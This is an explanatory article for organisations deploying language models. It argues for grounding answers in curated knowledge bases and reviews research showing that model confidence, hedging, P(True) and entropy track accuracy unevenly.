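# Grounding Language Model Outputs in External Knowledge Bases Instead of Model Self-Assessment

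## What grounding means and what it replaces

Grounding means making a language model answer from a source outside the model and then judging the answer against that source. It mainly concerns deployers, which are organisations that put an AI system to use, such as a bank with a customer chatbot or a council with an online enquiry desk. They are distinct from providers, which develop or supply the model. Every deployer has to decide how to judge whether its system's answers are right. It can ground them in an outside source, or it can rely on the model, on the view that a good enough model will usually be right and will indicate when an answer is uncertain.

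### What a model has to go on

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, at each step estimating which piece is likely to come next. The estimates depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training the model on an enormous collection of text. The weights contain nothing like a table of facts with a source for each entry. If the training text often stated that Paris is the capital of France, the model will very probably produce "Paris" when asked for the capital. It produces obscure facts and errors by the same process.

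A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its Claude models may lack accurate information about anything later. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* product page lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026, and the company says there that it will not retire the model before September 2027. A deployer who keeps the model that long will be relying on training text that ended more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026.

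A single cutoff date also makes the boundary of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. Anthropic publishes the date a model's training data ends and, for some models, an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, these dates are July 2025 and February 2025. Asking the model for its cutoff does not help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of tests for locating cutoffs, found models that gave too early a cutoff while inventing events from well after the real one. It also found several models with more than one partial cutoff.

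A model may fail to give a fact even when the fact predates its training cutoff. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321, which removed a line from every postal address. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models about old addresses. At least 20 had learned of the reform, meaning that they gave the right new province at least half the time when the question opened with the words "after the 2025 reorganization". Yet when nothing in the wording hinted at a change, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the questions. Adding just a date to the question restored the new answer, in the best case every time. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most but still got only 41 of 80 right without a cue. Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 could each name the successor of all 29 provinces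 that had been merged into another, but they gave the new names of renamed wards only 65%, 46% and 40% of the time, respectively, even when the question mentioned the reform.

Vietnam's wards are one example of a general pattern. Most facts appear rarely in web text, and models reproduce these less reliably than common ones, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research. Its legal example is directly relevant to deployers: models that do well on standardised bar exam questions frequently invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Much of this evidence comes from models older than those now in use, and researchers disagree about what goes wrong in the newer ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured separately whether leading models had stored a fact and whether they could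 recall it directly, without a reasoning step. The models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall was wide. That fits the Vietnamese result, where including a date in the question was often enough to get an answer the model had already stored. It may also mean that better recall will shrink the problem. The distinction matters less to a deployer today, since a customer who gets last year's province is misinformed whether the model never stored the new one or failed to recall it.

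Private facts, such as a firm's current refund terms or a customer's account balance, were presumably never in the training text, so better recall would not supply them.

Wrong answers matter more because they often don't look wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. False details can also appear among true ones. *Grounding*, a Stanford lecture by Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023), includes a model's answer on how to pay an AT&T phone bill. The answer reads like a helpful page from the company's website, but the postal address it gives for cheques is not an AT&T address, and a customer would have no reason to doubt the address more than the rest.

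Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often wrong answers sound sure. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with the key name removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges were slightly informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 40.2% is still a very high error rate for answers that sound sure. Half the questions were incomplete by design, which made them harder than ordinary ones, and the models were not the strongest available, so the percentages may not hold for commercial chatbots. But the weaker finding that the absence of a hedge is poor grounds for trust probably applies to most systems.

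### Grounded outputs and accurate outputs

Such errors are usually called hallucinations, but researchers disagree about what the word covers. Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, though many authors use the word for only one of these two faults. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests, reserves it for output that conflicts with the user's input or the training data, and uses "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge about the world.

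An example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, shows why researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge questions would call it correct. Each is right by their own ground truth, the reference answer against which they judge an output. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a hallucination rate should first specify what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Someone deploying a model has to make the same choices before the system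 goes live.

An output is grounded if every factual claim in it is supported by a named source outside the model. Datta and colleagues give a workable test, which a claim passes if a human reader of the source would affirm "According to the source, [claim]." Factual accuracy, by contrast, is agreement with the world. Grounding and accuracy usually go together, but a claim can have either without the other. This can be seen in four possible answers to the question of which province the area of Bình Dương, a Vietnamese province until the 2025 reform, belongs to today.

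| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Ho Chi Minh City", citing the official 2025 conversion table | "Bình Dương province", citing a list of provinces from 2024 |
| **Not grounded** | "Ho Chi Minh City", from the weights, with no document behind it | "Đồng Nai province", from the weights, with no document behind it |

Under the broad definition, three of these four answers contain a hallucination, which is a good reason to ask which definition any published hallucination rate is based on.

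*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual correctness test only if it makes a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is untrue. Suppose the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the reference reads "Jon Fosse". The answer "Jon Fosse, a Norwegian playwright" passes the correctness test but fails the faithfulness test, because the reference does not include his nationality or profession. The choice of test has a large effect on measurement. When the researchers compared automatic graders with human labels on 900 answers, graders that applied the faithfulness test erred mostly by failing answers that people had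 passed as correct.

Valjakka and colleagues aim their criticism at general knowledge benchmarks and do not conclude that faithfulness is the wrong test. They accept that a system answering from supplied documents should often meet this stricter standard. A good argument for this is that someone who sees only the bottom row of the table cannot tell the true answer from the false one. A deployer who rejects both must accept losing some correct answers.

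The top right cell is the more awkward one for advocates of grounding. Benchmark designers generally presume that their reference answers are right, but a deployer can't presume that its own files are. A system that faithfully repeats a superseded list of provinces is perfectly grounded and still sends parcels to the wrong place. With grounding, though, the mistake is in a document that has a date and usually an owner, so a person can find it and replace it, which nobody can do with an outdated association in a model's weights.

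### Answering with the book open

A model answering from its weights is often compared to a student taking a closed-book exam. Kalai and colleagues add that when a blank answer earns nothing, guessing is the better strategy, both for the student and for a model whose developers tune it to similar tests. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes the exam open-book. The book is the knowledge base, the collection of documents or records from which the deployer tells the system to answer. Software searches the knowledge base for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The deployer can update the knowledge base without retraining the model and can show users the source passages.

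Retrieving documents does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model may use the wrong passage or answer from memory anyway. Phan and Nguyen tested this by giving models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform together. Small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that had. Those five also differed from the small models in size or maker, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of prior knowledge. Either way, the choice of model still matters after retrieval, and so does leaving outdated documents in the knowledge base.

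That is why curation matters. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which is also retrieval, but the web contains both maps of Vietnam, along with much other material. Curation means that someone chooses which documents the system should rely on and keeps them current. The right selection depends on the use. Datta and colleagues suggest that a healthcare chatbot might answer from a specific set of journals.

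The advice to deployers is therefore to have the model answer from a curated source, and not to treat its confidence as evidence that an answer is right.

The second sentence concerns self-assessment, meaning any estimate a model gives of whether its own answer is correct. Examples include a stated "95% sure", a confident tone, and the model's approval of its answer after rereading it. The advice requires only that such signals be too weak to replace a source, not that they be worthless, and the hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted did have a little value. A deployer could accept this and still send low-confidence answers to a human reviewer.

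### Where the advice does not apply

Grounding suits questions that have an answer in some document. It makes little sense for fiction, where the task is to invent. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into types, excludes artistic and creative fiction from its definition of fabricated facts for this reason. Grounding is also a poor fit for brainstorming. Possible names for a bakery are neither true nor false, and requiring each to come from an approved document would rule out new ones. Even in a factual service, a sentence such as "Sure, I can help with that" needs no citation.

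Fiction can still serve as a source. If a publisher offers a chatbot about the Sherlock Holmes stories, the stories are its knowledge base, and "221B Baker Street" is the right answer when a user asks where Holmes lives.

The advice to use a knowledge base doesn't cover calculation, but the advice not to rely on the model's self-assessment still applies. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered two or three. The correct answer is one. A knowledge base is unlikely to hold that fact, so it makes more sense to count the letters with a few lines of code. The model's confidence is no better as evidence about spelling than it is about provinces.

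Many tasks mix invention with facts that need a source. A model drafting an advertisement for a savings account can invent the slogan, but it has to take the interest rate from the bank's current rate sheet.

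## How models rate their own answers, and how well the ratings track accuracy

A deployer can get a model's estimate of its own answer in several ways. The easiest is to look for words of doubt in the answer. The deployer can also ask the model for a percentage, have it judge its answer true or false, read the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. None of these involves looking anything up. Researchers have tested all of them, and how well the estimates track accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance, depending on the questions, the model and the way of asking.

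### How to tell whether a confidence signal is any good

Confidence ratings can be useful because they match accuracy on average or because they separate right answers from wrong ones, and they may do one well and the other not at all. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it marks every answer "80% sure", the rating is exactly right on average, but a reviewer can't use it to decide which answers to check. If it instead marks every right answer 51% and every wrong one 50%, the ratings are far too low for the right answers and far too high for the wrong ones, but a reviewer could find every mistake by checking only the answers marked 50%.

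Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measure calibration error by sorting answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. They take the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each group, then average the ten gaps. The error is zero for the chatbot that always claims 80% and about 49 percentage points for the other one. Some benchmarks square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

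AUROC measures the other quality. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The chatbot that always gives 80% confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the other chatbot scores a perfect 1.0. A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

Deployers who act on a model's confidence usually set a threshold and withhold any answer whose confidence falls below it. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither figure means much alone, because a system can reach a very low risk by answering almost nothing.

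Two small models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, show why both measures are necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the entity correctly in 38.8% of cases. But Llama gave a false description in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. Llama therefore had 69% coverage and 44% selective risk, while Gemma had 97% and 60%. Most deployers would prefer Llama, but a customer who gets no answer half the time is likely to stop asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions in the test.

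### Hedges that nobody asked for

Unprompted hedging is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees. To measure it, Sadi and colleagues had two people sort answers into three levels: hedged, qualified (answers with words like "likely" or "generally", as well as plain statements) and assertive (answers with words like "definitely"). These levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

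The models in the study hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so in most pairs of one right and one wrong answer, either both are hedged or neither is. Withholding every hedged answer would have removed about one answer in six and lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. The share of wrong answers given without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

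The models also often failed to hedge when a question left out information they needed. When the researchers removed the key name from a question, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the question referred to, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. The models hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the gap, or the assumption they had made to fill it, in only 27 of 471 answers. Customers often leave out such details ("how do I cancel it?"), so a deployer should expect models to guess and to word the guesses like any other answer.

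The exact figures depend on what counts as a hedge. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on this, but they reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. A looser definition might raise the AUROC somewhat, but raters would have to count a great many plain statements as hedges before hedging became a useful filter.

### Asking for a number

A deployer can ask a model how sure it is of an answer. This works with any model that accepts text, including closed models whose internals the deployer cannot see. But the number it returns is itself generated text, and two studies published six months apart reached nearly opposite conclusions about how useful that number is.

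In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (March 2026), Mason and Anand asked small open models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. Some questions were about ordinary facts, such as the capital of France, and some were about facts that sound unlikely, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats. Others had no true answer, either because nobody could know it (what is in the next room?) or because the researchers had made up the subject. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one about two times in three. Confidence was moderate on the ordinary facts and highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

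*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Each model gave its answer and its confidence together. After the researchers dropped one question with a disputed answer, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and the calibration errors were only about 3 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

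Both results can be right, because the two studies gave the models different problems. Every trivia question has an answer, and a model that gets one wrong has usually recalled the wrong name or date. This happens mostly with obscure subjects, where a lower confidence rating comes naturally. A model can get a high AUROC just by giving lower ratings to hard questions than to easy ones. Half of the 200 questions in Mason and Anand's main set had no answer, because they concerned nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events or invented citations, and the only right response was to decline. A model that starts describing an invented syndrome has already treated it as real. Its confidence then probably reflects how coherent the description is, which can be very coherent even though the syndrome is invented.

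The models differed too. Mason and Anand used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights), while the other study used DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much more capable commercial systems. Neither study varied the questions and the models separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the difference in results. Running the March questions on Sonnet 5 would help a lot to separate the two effects. Until someone does, a deployer should check which set of questions is more like the ones it receives. Customers sometimes ask about tariffs a company has never sold or discounts that do not exist, and the September figures are probably too optimistic for those questions.

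The September figures also depend on few errors, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. One more mistake by DeepSeek, rated above all its right answers, would have lowered its figure from 0.956 to about 0.86. Meyer and colleagues found that grading errors can make models look worse than they are. The scoring software had marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell", and one reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when the model's answer of eight was correct. When a grader marks a confident right answer wrong, the model looks overconfident. However, the researchers rechecked only the answers that the software had failed, so any wrong answers it had passed still counted as right.

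Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways that should give equivalent numbers, as the chance of being right on a scale from 0 to 100 and as the chance of being wrong. Compared with an earlier rating of the same answers, the numbers moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A deployer who withholds answers below 80% would therefore release or block some answers only because of the prompt's wording. The sensible remedy is to keep the prompt the same and choose the threshold using graded questions from the actual service. Grading requires reference answers, so even a deployer who relies on stated confidence needs an outside source for some questions.

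Longer answers mix true and false claims, and a single confidence rating for the whole answer cannot show which are which. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The average confidence was 92% for claims the articles supported and 83% for claims they contradicted. Few readers would take 83% as a warning that a claim is false, though this average is imprecise because only five claims were contradicted.

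### Judging an answer true or false

Much of the optimism about self-assessment goes back to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which remains the best-known test of the idea. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the "true" option, which they called P(True), rather than having it write a reply.

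Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, sets out a version of the calculation for a model that replies with the word "True" or "False". Before producing each piece of text, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every piece it could produce. The logit of "False" is subtracted from the logit of "True", and the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

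P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_True − ℓ_False))

With logits of 2.0 for "True" and 0.5 for "False", the difference is 1.5 and P(True) is 0.82. Equal logits give 0.5.

In the 2022 tests, answers that the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This held on average across trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The advantage grew with model size, which the team took as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, at least where the answers were short.

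The good results depended on conditions that a deployer may not be able to meet. P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples from the same kind of task, as many as 20. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. The same models were very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but much less so when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Choosing that option is roughly equivalent to declining to answer, and the result fits what Mason and Anand later found with invented syndromes.

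Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each training question they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. A predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Adding other kinds of task to the training raised the last two figures to 0.752 and 0.853. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, so at least in this case the model's estimate responded to evidence the researchers supplied.

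These were mostly plain language models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant and can upset its calibration. Phalod's study, from May 2026, tested whether running a model a second time to get P(True) works any better than using the probabilities a deployer already has from the first run. It compared P(True) with the likelihood of the answer, calculated by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and converting the totals for all the options into shares of 100%. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROCs with the standard prompt were as follows.

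| Model | ARC-Challenge, P(True) | ARC-Challenge, likelihood | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

P(True) beat likelihood for three of the five models on the science questions and for none of the five on the misconceptions. The comparison is imperfect because the two signals sometimes rated different answers, but the pattern is clear. Model size does not explain it either, because the DeepSeek model is slightly larger than Qwen-7B and its P(True) was useless on both tests.

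The AUROCs understate the consequences for a deployer. On the science questions, Qwen-7B was wrong 39.8% of the time. Withholding the half of its answers with the lowest P(True) cut the error rate among the rest to 12.1%, and the model could answer 46.3% of the questions while keeping errors at or below 10%. On TruthfulQA, it could answer only 0.3% of the questions within the same limit. Phalod suggests, but doesn't claim to have shown, that a model's self-checks may catch shaky reasoning more easily than fluent falsehoods. If so, self-checks are weakest on errors that were already common in the training text, which probably include outdated postal addresses.

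Stronger models seem to be better at rating their own answers, at least on trivia. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to report P(True) as a number in a second request, and found AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959, respectively. DeepSeek was underconfident, since its P(True) averaged 77.6% but 90.9% of its answers were right.

### Uncertainty in the words themselves

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the pieces of text, or tokens, that could come next:

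H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token, and the result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, the entropy is about 0.06 nats. If it divides the probability evenly among four tokens, the entropy is about 1.39 nats. Software can average the entropy over a whole answer. A high average indicates many points where the model could easily have continued differently.

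Mason and Anand computed token entropy for the four small models on their 200 questions and found a pooled AUROC of 0.757. The same model families had given inverted numbers when asked for their confidence, so the token probabilities evidently contained information about errors that the stated confidence did not. The paper also argues formally that no supervisor who sees only text can reliably recover such information. Five other models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88, although the researchers had only the five most likely tokens at each step for these models.

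They also tested how much entropy would help an organisation that can check only some of its answers. Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning that the model had either answered correctly or rightly declined. The researchers then used entropy to choose 30% of the responses for checking and replaced each fabrication they found with a refusal, which raised the figure to 90.2%. Choosing at random would have raised it to about 83%. Choosing the longest responses, on the theory that invented answers run long, raised it to 87.6%, less than three points below the result with entropy.

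Entropy fails badly on citations because invented references have lower entropy than real ones. A model can produce "Smith et al., 2024" fluently because the format is familiar, but it is less certain of the specific details of a real publication. Mason and Anand stopped using entropy for citations and instead looked up whether the cited work exists, which brought the share of acceptable responses to 91.8%. This is particularly relevant to legal and medical deployers, for whom a false citation may be the worst kind of error.

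Mason and Anand point out that many providers of leading models no longer supply token probabilities. Without these, a deployer can't calculate token entropy or P(True) from logits, and has to work with the model's text output.

### Asking several times

Token entropy has a further weakness, which is that it counts uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model may be undecided between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" without being in any doubt about the city. Repeated sampling gets around this. Most systems choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and one can simply count how often they match. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the sampled answers by meaning and then applies the entropy formula to the groups:

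SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c (in the simplest version, which ignores how probable each sample was).

Suppose a deployer asks a model ten times when Vietnam's provincial mergers took effect. Nine of the samples give September 1, 2025, in various wordings, and one gives the correct date, July 1, 2025. There are two groups, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

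−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats.

Ten different dates would have given 2.30 nats, so 0.33 looks low. A system that releases low-entropy answers would release the September date, and a majority vote would also discard the only correct sample. If the ten samples had been spread evenly over five dates, the entropy would have been 1.61 nats and the system could have flagged the question. The method detects guesses that vary, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently, because all ten samples come from the same weights.

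Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question and used the share that matched the original as a confidence score. This score had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, far below the AUROC of the models' stated confidence on the same questions. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the original error. Averaging the agreement score with stated confidence brought no reliable improvement.

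This was a crude version of sampling. Three extra samples allow only four possible scores, which produces many ties, and the researchers matched answers by their text and accepted aliases instead of grouping them by meaning. More samples and better grouping would probably raise the AUROC. But they would do little to catch a mistake that the model repeats in almost every sample, and each extra sample requires more computation.

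Rephrasing the question is another way to get varied answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested small models on facts such as a person's place of death. The researchers wrote a statement for each possible answer and took the one the model rated most probable as its choice. Most models were overconfident with a single phrasing. The researchers then averaged the confidence in the chosen answer across five phrasings, counting zero for any phrasing that produced a different answer. For example, if four of the five phrasings give the same answer at 90% confidence, the average is 72%. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the calibration error from 19 percentage points to 5.

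A score that Kissling and colleagues modelled on semantic entropy did much worse for the same model, with an error of 44 points. This is probably in part because the formula averages the confidence within each distinct answer before comparing the answers, so an answer that four phrasings produced counts for no more than an answer that only one produced. The same five responses can therefore give a well-calibrated estimate or a very poor one, depending on the formula used to combine them.

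### The leading models in late 2026

Most of the models so far are small, but someone choosing a model to deploy today will want figures for the best ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, and allows a model to decline to answer. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, with 79% of the questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or one for every six or seven it got right, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

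The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2 this comes to about 57%, so when the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had a rate of only 4%, which seems to show that a leading developer can make a model decline when it does not know.

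However, a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, and on an earlier version of the test Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, at 1%. A model with a fairly low rate can also give more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and classed it among the more reliable models. Those figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. With partial answers set aside, its selective risk (the share of its answers that were wrong) was about 58%.

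The leading models have clearly improved since then. In 2025, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly. The current version of the test has different questions, but Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy, so if anything the comparison understates the progress. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered 67% of questions correctly and about 24% wrongly on the earlier, easier version.

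Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, requires models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. When it appeared in early 2025, models typically had less than 10% accuracy and a calibration error above 80 points. That spring, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that two new OpenAI models had much lower calibration errors than earlier models. Errors have continued to fall. In late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points.

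A calibration error of 39 points is still very large, and a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of its calibration error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists leaderboard results as of May 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 51, while another model with 46.5% accuracy had an error of 20. A model that claimed 97% confidence in every answer and got 46% right would have about the same error as Gemini. The article also lists errors of 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

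The choice of questions accounts for some of this. Scale Labs and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance). This tends to select questions that models answer wrongly with high confidence, so the calibration errors are probably higher than they would be on a random set of equally difficult questions. But the selection used older models, and it is less obvious why newer ones are so overconfident on the same questions. The leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it marks as new, with an accuracy of 46.1% and no calibration figure.

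## Why training leaves models poor judges of their own accuracy

Overconfidence appears in models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its causes probably lie in methods that all three companies use. Kalai and colleagues examine two stages of training. They prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to false statements even if all the training text is true. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant and compare versions by their scores on tests, most of which reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Mason and Anand argue that, under certain assumptions, training cannot produce a model that reliably answers when an answer exists and declines when none does.

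### False statements from true text

The proof for pretraining turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false, and ask a program to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every text. The program accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a cut-off, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

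err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test set that the model misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid texts, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and the cut-off is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training data.

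When the program accepts a false text, the model produces that text with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the text's weight in the test set. The program rejects a true text when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. Unless δ is large, the model must still give the texts below this cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training data. The true texts can account for only a little of that total, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest goes to false ones.

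Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 false dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the program rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test set, so err_iiv is 0.5. If δ is zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

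Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling would improve its predictions, and training makes that kind of improvement. So a pretrained model can often be wrong and still have probabilities that match its error rate fairly well. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a model according to rewards. Pretraining therefore explains models' errors better than their overconfidence.

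### Facts seen once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training text alone. They use the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

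err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. If there are many such items, there are probably many more that the sample missed, and the share of the sample they make up estimates how often the next item will be new. Applied to facts in training text, this share estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the text never contained. The facts that appear once are not themselves the ones the model gets wrong, since it may well remember them.

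The guarantee is useful only for very large collections. With a million training examples, the third term is about 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate falls from 20% to below 8%. With a billion examples, the term is about half a percentage point.

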